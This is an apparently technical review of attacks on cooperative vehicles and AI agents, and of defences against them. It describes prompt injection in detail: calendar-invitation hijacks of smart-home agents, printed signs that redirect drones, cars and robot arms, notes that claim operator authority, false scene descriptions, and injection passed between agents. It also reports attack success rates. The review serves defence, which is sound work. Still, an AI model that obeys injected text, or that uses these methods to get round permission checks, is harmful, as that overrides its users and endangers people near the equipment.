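Misbehaviour detection means checking the content of messages from senders whose identity is already established. The method that Zhang and colleagues developed, called CAD, looks for contradictions between what different vehicles observe:

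1. Each vehicle makes a map that divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas. Areas that its laser cannot reach are unknown.
2. It sends the map to the other vehicles, along with the estimated motion of each object.
3. The receiving vehicle moves the objects on every map to where they should be at the same moment.
4. It looks for areas that are free on one map and occupied on another, and ignores conflicts below a set size.
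5. It merges the maps. Its own map takes priority, and any other area in conflict becomes unknown.
6. It compares the merged map with the objects detected from the shared sensor data. A detected car in a free area may be fake, and an occupied area without a detected object may contain a car that an attacker has erased.

The last step matters most because an attacker can send a false map that agrees with the false sensor data. In the headline result, CAD detected 91.5 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 3 percent. Results for individual types of attack were lower, between 81 and 84 percent.

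Maps from vehicles that send correct data can also conflict. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 1.4 metres in the tenth of a second between two laser scans, so two accurate maps may show it in different places. When Zhang and colleagues added timing errors, CAD caught 60 percent of falsely detected objects with motion correction and 35 percent without it. Step 4 sets a minimum conflict size to allow for small position errors.

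If no honest vehicle can see an area, such as the road behind a lorry, their maps give no evidence for or against an object there, so an attacker can add a fake car without contradicting their data. In the simulations, the honest vehicles together could see 95.6 percent of the area within 30 metres of the victim, but each scenario had three to five connected vehicles. On a road with only the attacker and the victim, the victim can check the attacker's data only against its own map.

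Attackers can also back up each other's false reports. Adding a second attacker reduced detection by 5 percent on average, but the effect depends on how many honest vehicles can see the same place. If two vehicles report a free road and two report an obstacle, a vote cannot settle which is right. An attacker can also send false data only to the victim, so the other vehicles don't see it and can't dispute it.

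Excluding a sender requires more evidence than ignoring one message. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is malicious. Malicious vehicles contradict the others in 80 percent of encounters, and honest ones do so in 2 percent. After one contradiction, the chance that the sender is malicious is only about 4 percent. After contradictions in all three of three encounters, it is about 98 percent, provided that an honest vehicle's errors are independent. In practice they may not be, because a misaligned sensor can make an honest car contradict the others every time. Three contradictions are therefore a good reason to stop using a vehicle's data, but not to accuse its owner of deliberately sending false data.

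A warning also has to arrive in time. In the scenarios with recorded data, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 21 metres in 1.5 seconds. It needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, but about 24 metres if a wet road limits its braking to 4 metres per second squared.

### Small errors that add up

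CAD works best against large falsifications. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that slightly shifts the apparent position of a real car instead of inventing or erasing one. If a car 4 metres long appears half a metre to the side of its true position, the maps conflict over about 2 square metres. CAD would ignore this conflict because its minimum conflict size was about 2.7 square metres.

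An error of half a metre can matter because driving software predicts where other cars are going. Suppose a car's false position moves sideways by 10 centimetres in each of five scans, a tenth of a second apart. The error is then only half a metre, but the car appears to be moving sideways at 1 metre per second. If the software assumes that this motion will continue for three seconds, it predicts a shift of 3 metres, almost a full lane.

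In simulations that included the victim's reactions, making a neighbouring car seem to drift into the victim's lane caused needless braking in 75 percent of scenarios. Making an approaching car seem to move away increased the risk of a collision in 40 percent of scenarios. Five existing defences, including CAD, detected fewer than 13 percent of the attacks. Some of these defences examine the feature map as a whole, but the attack changes only about 50 of its roughly 140,000 locations.

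Zhang and colleagues therefore built a detector that examines only the data around objects that could affect the car's driving. It caught between 58 and 84 percent of the attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If that rate applied to every scan at ten scans a second, a car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average, so it would need several alarms in a row before acting. The attacker needs a copy of the victim's perception model, but participants often have one because many of these systems use the same model in every vehicle.

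A designer could block this attack by using shared data only for areas that the car's own sensors cannot see. The car would lose some accuracy for distant objects, and false data about hidden areas would still get through. Zhang and colleagues regard attacks on hidden areas as less dangerous, because the affected objects tend to be far away. In their example, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. That argument is weaker in a city, where a parked lorry can hide a cyclist a few metres ahead.

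### Safety guarantees between machines

Vehicles can exchange guarantees about their own behaviour as well as data about the road. One form is the conditional safety certificate, a machine-readable statement of what a system guarantees as long as certain conditions hold. The survey *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) credits the idea to Schneider and colleagues. These certificates apply the assume-guarantee contract to machines that first meet during operation.

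*WAP* (2021) describes how the certificates work. Safety experts or an authorised body check the safety argument in advance, as for an ordinary certificate, but the certificate contains several versions of the guarantee, each with its own conditions. Some conditions are demands, which another machine must satisfy with a guarantee of its own. Others are runtime evidence, such as the measured delay of a radio link, which the machine checks itself. When two machines meet, their software compares demands with guarantees and selects a version whose conditions are all true.

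Take two cars travelling at the same speed v. The follower must be able to stop without hitting the leader, even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. If the follower takes t seconds to react and can brake at a rate of at least b, and the leader brakes at a rate of at most B, which is no less than b, the smallest safe gap is

gap = v × t + v² / 2b − v² / 2B.

Let v be 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) and b be 5 metres per second squared. Assume that no car on this road can brake at more than 8. The follower's certificate could then contain three versions:

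| What the leader guarantees | What the follower checks | Reaction time t | Leader's hardest braking B | Safe gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Its own radar works | 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 35 m |
| It announces braking at once | Radar works; radio delay is short | 0.2 s | 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| It announces braking at once and brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | Radar works; radio delay is short | 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 11 m |

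The leader can guarantee gentle braking only while its sensors show that the road ahead is clear for long enough. When fog comes down, it has to withdraw the guarantee, and the follower must increase the gap from 11 to 19 metres, which takes four seconds if the gap grows by 2 metres a second. The guarantee must therefore hold for at least four seconds after the leader withdraws it, and the leader's safety argument has to allow for that.

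A digital dependability identity is a broader, machine-readable description of a system's dependability, which can include security as well as safety. Other systems can combine it with their own descriptions and analyse the result. *WAP* presents conditional certificates as a first step towards it. Adler and Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering describe another use in a piece for KAN, a German occupational safety and standards body. Developers can build the assumptions of a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, into the system's software. The software can then monitor those assumptions during operation and reveal weaknesses in the argument early.

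### When a partner's guarantee is false

Suppose the leader is certified to brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared but brakes at 8. The follower is 11 metres behind and needs a gap of 19, so it hits the leader at a relative speed of about 30 kilometres an hour, even though its own brakes and software worked as certified. The leader's certificate may have a valid signature from a reputable test centre and still be wrong because someone modified the car, the test centre made a mistake, or an intruder took over the braking software.

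The following car can measure the radio delay and its distance from the leader. Its radar can also confirm that the car ahead exists and is slowing down, which protects against some false messages. But the follower cannot verify a claim about how hard the leader will brake in an emergency until the leader does so.

A cautious designer could therefore rely on a partner's promise only where the harm from a broken one is acceptable. In this example, not relying on the braking limit adds 8 metres to the gap and removes the danger of this crash. The follower would still rely on the leader to announce its braking promptly. If the leader braked fully without an announcement, a follower 19 metres behind that took one second to react by radar would need another 16 metres to avoid a crash. Only the 35-metre gap is safe without cooperation from the leader.

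Conditional certificates and dependability identities appear to be mostly at the research stage. *WAP* describes the certificates as not yet mature enough, and Adler and Kläs recommend more research on safety cases and that researchers take a greater part in writing standards. Manufacturers would also have to agree on what each guarantee means. A guarantee such as "brakes at no more than 6" is of little use to a following vehicle if one company measures it on a dry road with an empty car and another measures it on a downhill slope with a full load.

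## Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material a language model will read, so that it acts on them as if its user had given them. A false price or position affects a controller only through the calculation that uses it, but a language model may treat a sentence it reads as a request. The tank is vulnerable to this through the operators' messages. Someone who broke into a contractor's email account could write an email containing instructions for the model that prepares messages for the controller. If a member of staff forwarded that email, the model would read the instructions along with the rest of the text.

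### Why there is no boundary between instructions and data

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. An application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text into one sequence. The model then calculates, for every possible next token,

P(next token | all the tokens so far).

The application picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The sequence includes both the developer's rules and the contractor's email. A label marking where the email begins and ends is also made of tokens, so it can make the model less likely to follow an instruction in the email but cannot prevent it. Models that accept pictures convert them into numbers and process them in the same network as the text, so writing on a sign in a picture can have the same effect as writing in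 an email.

Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into a web form and the database ran it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. The models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so developers try to add one through training and labels. David C calls the models "inherently confusable" and suggests that they may be unsuitable for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This argument is about how today's models work and does not rule out a different design. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection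 may never be fully solved.

### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed how outside text could reach household equipment through Google's Gemini assistants. They attacked only their own accounts. In one case, the steps were:

1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The user asks the assistant about upcoming events.
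3. A calendar agent, a component that can read and edit the calendar, fetches the titles and passes them to the main model.
4. The user sends a routine reply. The main model, which still has the title in its sequence of tokens, calls the agent that controls smart-home devices.
5. That agent opens a window in the user's home.

Google had prevented the agents from starting one another, and each kept its working text private. But the calendar agent had to share its output, including the title, with the main model, which could start any agent. The attacker could therefore control the window without breaking into an account. The same method switched on a boiler and the lights.

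The study covers 14 scenarios, which also include deleting appointments and streaming video of the user. Nassi and colleagues recorded demonstrations but did not measure success rates, so the study shows that such attacks were possible but not how often they would work. They rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse, on a scale adapted from a car-security standard, mainly because the attacker needed only a laptop, the victim's email address and a common request from the victim. Calendar settings also matter, since users can hide invitations from unknown senders.

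The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a reply printed in the paper, Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but said it had sped up its work on defences because of them. It added confirmation requests for sensitive actions such as controlling devices, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for malicious instructions. Google then reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences were robust against them. A confirmation request can stop an attack that the classifiers fail to recognise, but only if the user reads it.

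### Signs that redirect drones, cars and robot arms

An attacker can influence a model that takes its input from a camera using only a printed sign. Checks for false sensor signals will not detect the attack because the camera records the sign accurately. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find wording and colours that changed a model's decision across several images of a scene. They tested the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL, a smaller open model. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model made the decision the attacker wanted. The first three rows are for images not used in the search.

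| Task and attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone: land on an unsafe roof | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Drone: follow the wrong car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Car: make a wrong driving decision | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Real robotic vehicle: drive on, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Real robotic vehicle: drive on, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

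Burbano and colleagues report a top success rate of 95.5 percent for the car-following task in simulation, but the highest average in their detailed results is 92.5 percent. Their figure of at least 87 percent on the real vehicle applies only to GPT-4o. InternVL mistakenly made the attacker's preferred driving decision in a third of the images even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

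In the test with the real vehicle, another vehicle blocked the way, so the safe command was to stop. GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. Better obstacle detection would therefore not have helped. In a separate flight simulation, a drone always landed on a clear roof when there was no sign, but chose a roof covered in debris in 92 percent of runs when that roof had a sign on it.

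Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, compared different kinds of sign. They gave three models still photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. Each model had to choose an item and a basket. With three commands, three table layouts, 21 notes and ten repeats, this made

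3 × 3 × 3 × 21 × 10 = 5,670 trials.

Twenty of the 21 notes tried to change the plan, and the other was a harmless greeting. Attacks succeeded in 27.0 percent of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent on Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never caused the kind of wrong choice the attacks aimed for. No robot arm moved, so these figures describe only plans.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator, a system or a safety rule worked in 57 to 80 percent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, and in 6 to 13 percent on Qwen. More detailed commands did not always protect the models. Notes that proposed a different sorting rule never worked when the command stated no rule, but when it stated one, they worked in 20 percent of trials on GPT-4o and 38 percent on Gemini.

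Each model also gave a short explanation of its plan, and 99.9 percent of the successful attacks came with an explanation that mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore close to the share of trials in which the model mentioned the note, multiplied by the share of those in which it complied:

- GPT-4o: 0.351 × 0.767 = 0.27
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.521 × 0.564 = 0.29
- Qwen3-VL-32B: 0.242 × 0.207 = 0.05

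Gemini mentioned the notes more often than GPT-4o but complied with a smaller share of them. A robot that has to read labels needs to notice text, so its developer would do better to reduce the share of notes it complies with than how often it mentions them.

When one model controls several robots, text that one robot sees can redirect another. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, tested this in a simulated kitchen with GPT-4o-mini. They inserted a false notice into the first robot's observations, as if its camera had read it. In all five runs, the second robot then carried out some of the actions the attacker wanted. A notice given to the second robot never affected the first. The researchers attribute this to the order in which the robots appear in the model's input, but the model receives the whole input before it chooses any action, so the cause is uncertain.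 Using a separate model call for each robot reduced the spread from one robot to the other but did not make the robots safe.

In 13 of 30 runs with teams of two or three robots, the team achieved the attacker's goal and also finished its assigned job. An operator who checked only whether the job was complete would have missed these attacks. Longer attacks were harder to carry out. In tests with one robot, attacks through the robot's observations achieved an average of 63 percent of a goal with two separate actions, but only 15 percent of a goal with four actions that depended on each other.

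### Training, filters and masking

Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over instructions in outside text. They also mark outside text as data and use filters, separate programs that look for injected instructions. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences against the same 20 notes. In the first, they told the model to ignore any instructions in the photograph. In the second, they sent the plan back to the same model in a fresh call and asked whether the plan followed the original command. The third defence covered any text detected in the photograph before the model received it. The table shows how often attacks still succeeded.

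| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Covering the text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but that task did not require reading. Samarakoon and colleagues expect worse performance on tasks that do, such as finding a warehouse shelf or identifying medicine, though they did not measure it. Covering text would also stop the Spot inspection robot from reading the unit on a pressure gauge. A self-driving car may need to obey a handwritten sign held up by a road worker, so Burbano and colleagues reject ignoring all text as a general solution. The second check preserves the text but adds delay because it requires another model call.

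The zeros in the last row are also weaker evidence than they look. Each model faced 1,800 attack trials with the text covered, but these reused the same 20 notes. If we treat those notes as independent samples of what attackers might write, zero successes in 20 puts the 95 percent upper bound on a new note's chance of success at about 14 percent. The real chance may be far lower, since covering text works the same way whatever the words are, but this defense depends on the text detector finding every note. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to write notes that it misses.

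### Newer models and repeated attempts

The models in these sign and robot tests are no longer the newest. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Developers now publish injection results in system cards, which report a model's safety tests, and the results show large improvements.

According to The Decoder, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 through a web browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model was the company's most robust yet on an external injection benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s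 GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, such as the forwarded messages that a plant's AI system might read.

The number of attack attempts can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model whose system card appeared in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8 percent with one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent.

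If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the success rate would have reached

1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ = 79 percent

after only eight attempts. The slower rise suggests that some test cases were much easier to attack than others. This makes it hard to extend a result to more attempts than the test allowed. Opus 5's 2.0 percent after 15 attempts could stay near 2 percent after 200, if only a few cases are vulnerable at all. It could also rise to about 24 percent, if each new set of 15 attempts has the same chance as the first. An attacker who learns from failures could do better still.

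Low success rates also add up across many targets. If the 2.0 percent applied to waterworks, an attacker who made 15 attempts at each of 1,000 sites would succeed at about 20. When the sites all use the same model and software, a message that works at one may work at all of them. David C recommends logging the model's failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. However, someone with access to the same model can practise elsewhere.

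No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which by the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the success rate, and only for attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's September results for coding, computer use and web browsing are good evidence that newer models resist injected instructions better, but they do not measure how a model responds to a sign in front of a robot or a note about a water main.

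### False warnings that stop work

Text can also stop a machine from doing its job by reporting a danger that does not exist. Nagaraja and colleagues told a simulated kitchen robot to put food in a fridge, but also gave it a false report that the fridge was faulty and a suggestion to put the food elsewhere. In all ten runs, the robot put nothing in the fridge, and it followed the suggestion in only one. Without the false report, it had completed the task in seven of ten runs. The report appeared in the robot's instructions in half of the runs and in its observations in the other half, and it stopped the work in both cases. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, also found that text placed in a robot's surroundings could reduce its ability to plan legitimate tasks, by 77 percent with Qwen3-VL and 57 percent with GPT-4o.

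Training a model to ignore such warnings would be risky, since some of them are true. Suppose the controller reads in a forwarded email that the tank's pump is overheating, and stops the pump. If the tank holds 550 cubic metres, somebody has time to look at the pump or check a temperature sensor on its motor before the water runs low. If nobody does, the runtime monitor will restart the pump before the volume falls below 200 cubic metres, regardless of the email. Restarting it protects the town's supply from a false warning, but could damage the pump if the warning is true. The operator could use an independent temperature reading to tell whether the warning is true.

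### False descriptions that contain no instruction

An attacker can also mislead a model without telling it to do anything. In many robots, the planning model receives a written description of the surroundings that lists objects, their locations, what the robot can do with them and whether its last action worked. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered a few entries in such descriptions and left the user's instruction unchanged. If an entry gives the wrong location for an object, a model that follows the user's instruction will send the robot to the wrong place.

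The researchers tested three models in three simulated environments, counting only tasks that the system completed correctly when it was not under attack. On average, the attack changed the plan to serve the attacker's goal in 99 percent of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 97 percent with Qwen-3.6-Plus and 79 percent with GPT-5.6-luna. The robot achieved that goal in only 46 to 48 percent of cases, because many plans included steps that it could not carry out.

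In one of the environments, a simulated home, older attacks that used injected commands or other manipulative prompts changed GPT-5.6-luna's plan in at most 6.7 percent of cases, while false descriptions changed it in 47.6 percent. A model that resists injected instructions may therefore still be misled by false facts. A filter that looks for commands would find none in these descriptions, and even perfectly separating instructions from data would not help, because the model uses the descriptions as data.

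Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can already alter the description, for instance because a component that produces it has failed or is under the attacker's control. These percentages therefore do not measure the chance that an outsider could carry out the whole attack. They also made a humanoid robot leave its planned route and walk towards a computer, but they typed the description by hand instead of using the robot's cameras. The demonstration shows that a false description can change a real robot's movement, but not how an attacker would get one into the system.

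A forwarded email could be enough to make the tank overflow. Suppose the tank holds 850 cubic metres and the sensor correctly reads 850, but an email falsely states that the sensor has been reading 200 too high since its last service. The learned controller may then request full pumping. As long as the monitor uses the sensor's own reading, it will still limit the pump to a safe rate. If the software also applies the email's correction to the monitor's reading, the monitor will calculate with 650 and allow full pumping, and the tank can overflow just as it would with a faulty sensor. Sensor corrections should therefore come from measuring the water rather than from an email.

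## Stopping untrusted content from authorising actions

A filter for injected instructions has to catch every one, however the attacker words it. Engineers can instead let the model read anything and have a program outside the model control which commands take effect, based on who is entitled to give them.

Defences inside or around the model have a poor record, which is a good reason to try stopping untrusted content from authorising actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve such defences, including filters, special training and markings around outside text. Most of the twelve had originally reported almost no successful attacks, but attackers who knew how a defence worked and adapted to it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against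 most of the twelve.

The outside program can't block everything that depends on outside text, because useful tasks often need it. Instead, it should let outside text fill in details of the user's request but not add to the request. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent may learn the file's name from a search result, but it may not follow an instruction in that result to send a copy to another address.

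### Integrity labels, reference monitors and least privilege

Most of these defences use ideas from 1970s computer security. An integrity label ranks data by how far the system's owner trusts its source. In Kenneth Biba's 1977 model, a program that reads low-ranked data drops to that rank, and a low-ranked program may not change anything ranked higher. When the language model at the waterworks reads a contractor's email, it drops to the contractor's rank and can no longer command the pump.

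A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. The tank's runtime monitor is already in the right place, between the controller and the pump, but it checks only whether a pump rate is physically safe.

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. A model that summarises messages needs to display text but doesn't need access to the pump.

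### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines these ideas, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's components. Suppose an operator asks an assistant to read the contractor's latest email, put the closure times in the shift log and send them to the duty engineer.

1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts two times, writes them in the log and sends them to the engineer.
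2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns the two times. It has no tools, so it cannot send or change anything.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it, and keeps track of which values depend on which.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

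If the email also contains "stop the pump", the planning model never receives that sentence, and the program it wrote has no step that involves the pump. The sentence may mislead the quarantined model, but the worst that model can do is return wrong times.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that this protection holds only if the quarantined model does not control any part of the plan. Outside data can also determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the program includes the line "if the email reports a burst main, stop the pump", anyone who can send a convincing email can stop the pump.

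The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, email and office chat, with injected instructions in the material that the agent reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection succeeded among the kinds of attack that CaMeL is meant to stop.

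Strict policies can reduce task completion by much more than seven percentage points. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. They also found gaps in its tracking. For example, a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, and a tracker that tags only the variables a program changes will miss this.

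### When one agent gives another its instructions

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

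The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent that sends notifications. That agent's planning model trusted the whole request, so when it read the hidden instruction, it added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. The waterworks would have the same weakness if one model summarised the contractor's email and another model received that summary as part of its instructions.

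The researchers' solution gives each agent two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In 949 attacks on each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9 percent without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels. Most of the improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent of the time on Claude Fable 5, and never on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the benchmark's attacks and doesn't show that the model would resist stronger ones.

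The success rate dropped more on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialist agents. Running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Adding the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models.

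### Rules for every tool call

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around it. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead sits between an existing agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. A rule such as "send a Slack message, but only to Alice" names a tool and the values it may receive. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has read any outside content. It may propose changes during the task, when an attacker may already have influenced it. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. The change needs approval if they would, and otherwise takes effect at once.

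With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, with little effect on the agent's ordinary work. In that test, the system automatically approved every expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. Expansions made up only 6 percent of rule changes, and when a person reviewed all of them as well as the initial rules, no attack succeeded.

These attacks came from a fixed set that did not adapt to Progent, and fixed sets had also made the twelve model-level defences look strong. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran a small test of an attack on the model that writes Progent's rules. The attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8 percent of the time without Progent and 4.2 percent of the time with it. The new attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time.

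This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. The test used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one attack template. The template did worse than the standard attack, possibly because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45 to 27 percent. That drop is much larger than the one Shi and colleagues found with GPT-4o, perhaps because a weaker model wrote the rules.

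*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks an action immediately before a tool carries it out, when the exact command, the user's request and the recorded sources of the data are all available. An adaptive search achieved none of 30 unauthorised goals, though by the 3/n rule the true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent. The paper's mathematical guarantee also applies to a stricter version of the system than the one tested.

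### Safe actions that nobody authorised

A physical safety check can't replace these permission checks. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a robot told to deliver a package to Room 101. A sign says that the destination is now Room 103. The robot can drive there without hitting anything, so a physical safety check would not stop it, even though the package would go to the wrong room.

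Chepuri and Srivastava's design requires two approvals for each action. One program checks that the action is physically safe, and another checks it against a mission that the operator has digitally signed. The mission specifies the robot, the objects, the places and the time limit. In 240 trials with two language models, the models followed an injected change of mission 109 times, and the second check rejected all 109 resulting actions. These were preliminary tests of plans, and the researchers have not yet connected the system to a full robot simulator.

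The tank has the same problem. When it holds 550 cubic metres, the runtime monitor permits any pump rate from 0 to 150, so it would not stop an email from making the controller pump at full rate during the most expensive hour of the day.

Permissions can also apply to each part of a command. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, assign every field of a command to one kind of source. For example, a document may supply the text of a report, but only the user may choose where to send it. They replayed recorded events from several benchmarks, including 3,823 that the system should have rejected. When they treated all sources as equally trusted, the system wrongly accepted 94 percent of those events. The system therefore needs to distinguish between sources even if it checks every command.

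### Noninterference

Computer scientists have a strict definition of a system that keeps its secrets. Noninterference requires that two runs look the same to an observer if they differ only in their secret data. If a is what the attacker sends, s₁ and s₂ are two possible secrets, and Obs is everything the attacker then observes, noninterference means that

Obs(a, s₁) = Obs(a, s₂)

for every a, s₁ and s₂. Garby and colleagues proved a version of this for a small programming language for AI agents. It allows for the randomness of language models and ignores what an attacker could learn from whether a program finishes. Programmers can make exceptions, but they have to write each one explicitly, so a reviewer can find it.

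A useful agent needs such exceptions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. Its replies depend on the user's private calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it is doing what the user wants.

The definition also applies in the other direction, to untrusted data and protected commands. Two runs that differ only in an outside email must issue the same protected commands. An assistant that copies closure times from emails into a log can't meet this requirement for the log, because emails with different closure times must produce different entries. It can meet the requirement for the pump if no email is supposed to change the pump rate.

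### Relative security and the fence theorem

Dongol's alternative, from November 2026, compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys outside content. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker who can tell two secrets apart by watching it could also have told them apart by watching the reference agent. In symbols, whenever

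Obs_real(a, s₁) ≠ Obs_real(a, s₂),

there must be some input a′, possibly different from a, for which

Obs_ref(a′, s₁) ≠ Obs_ref(a′, s₂).

The assistant is still relatively secure if an injected instruction makes it reveal the user's free times, because the reference agent would have revealed them in response to an ordinary meeting request. Revealing a password-reset code would mean the assistant is not relatively secure, because no email could have made the reference agent do that.

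The fence theorem shows that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor restricts its tools in time. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor must permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call. An injected call can happen only after the agent has read the injection, and by then the monitor denies it. A denied call changes nothing that the attacker can observe, so the real agent's run looks the same as the reference agent's. Any difference between two secrets that shows up with the real agent therefore also shows up with the reference agent. Claude Code helped to write the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them.

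The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Trusted software fixes the plan before the agent reads any outside content, and then runs it.
- Every tool call and every read of outside content goes through the monitor.
- Each injected instruction causes a single tool call, and the times at which the model obeys do not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.
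- The run ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the proof also requires that the model doesn't obey injected instructions forever.

The first condition excludes the many agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along. Timing also matters for the fence, because an injected call can get through if the monitor withdraws the tools one step after the agent reads the email.

For physical equipment, the proof's most important exclusion is hijacking that leaks nothing, which Dongol states is out of scope. Suppose an email makes an agent run the tank's pump at full rate, and the attacker cannot observe the pump. Every run then looks the same to the attacker whatever the secrets are, so the agent counts as relatively secure even if the tank overflows. Most attacks on physical equipment would probably be of this kind, since the attacker wants to cause an action rather than learn a secret.

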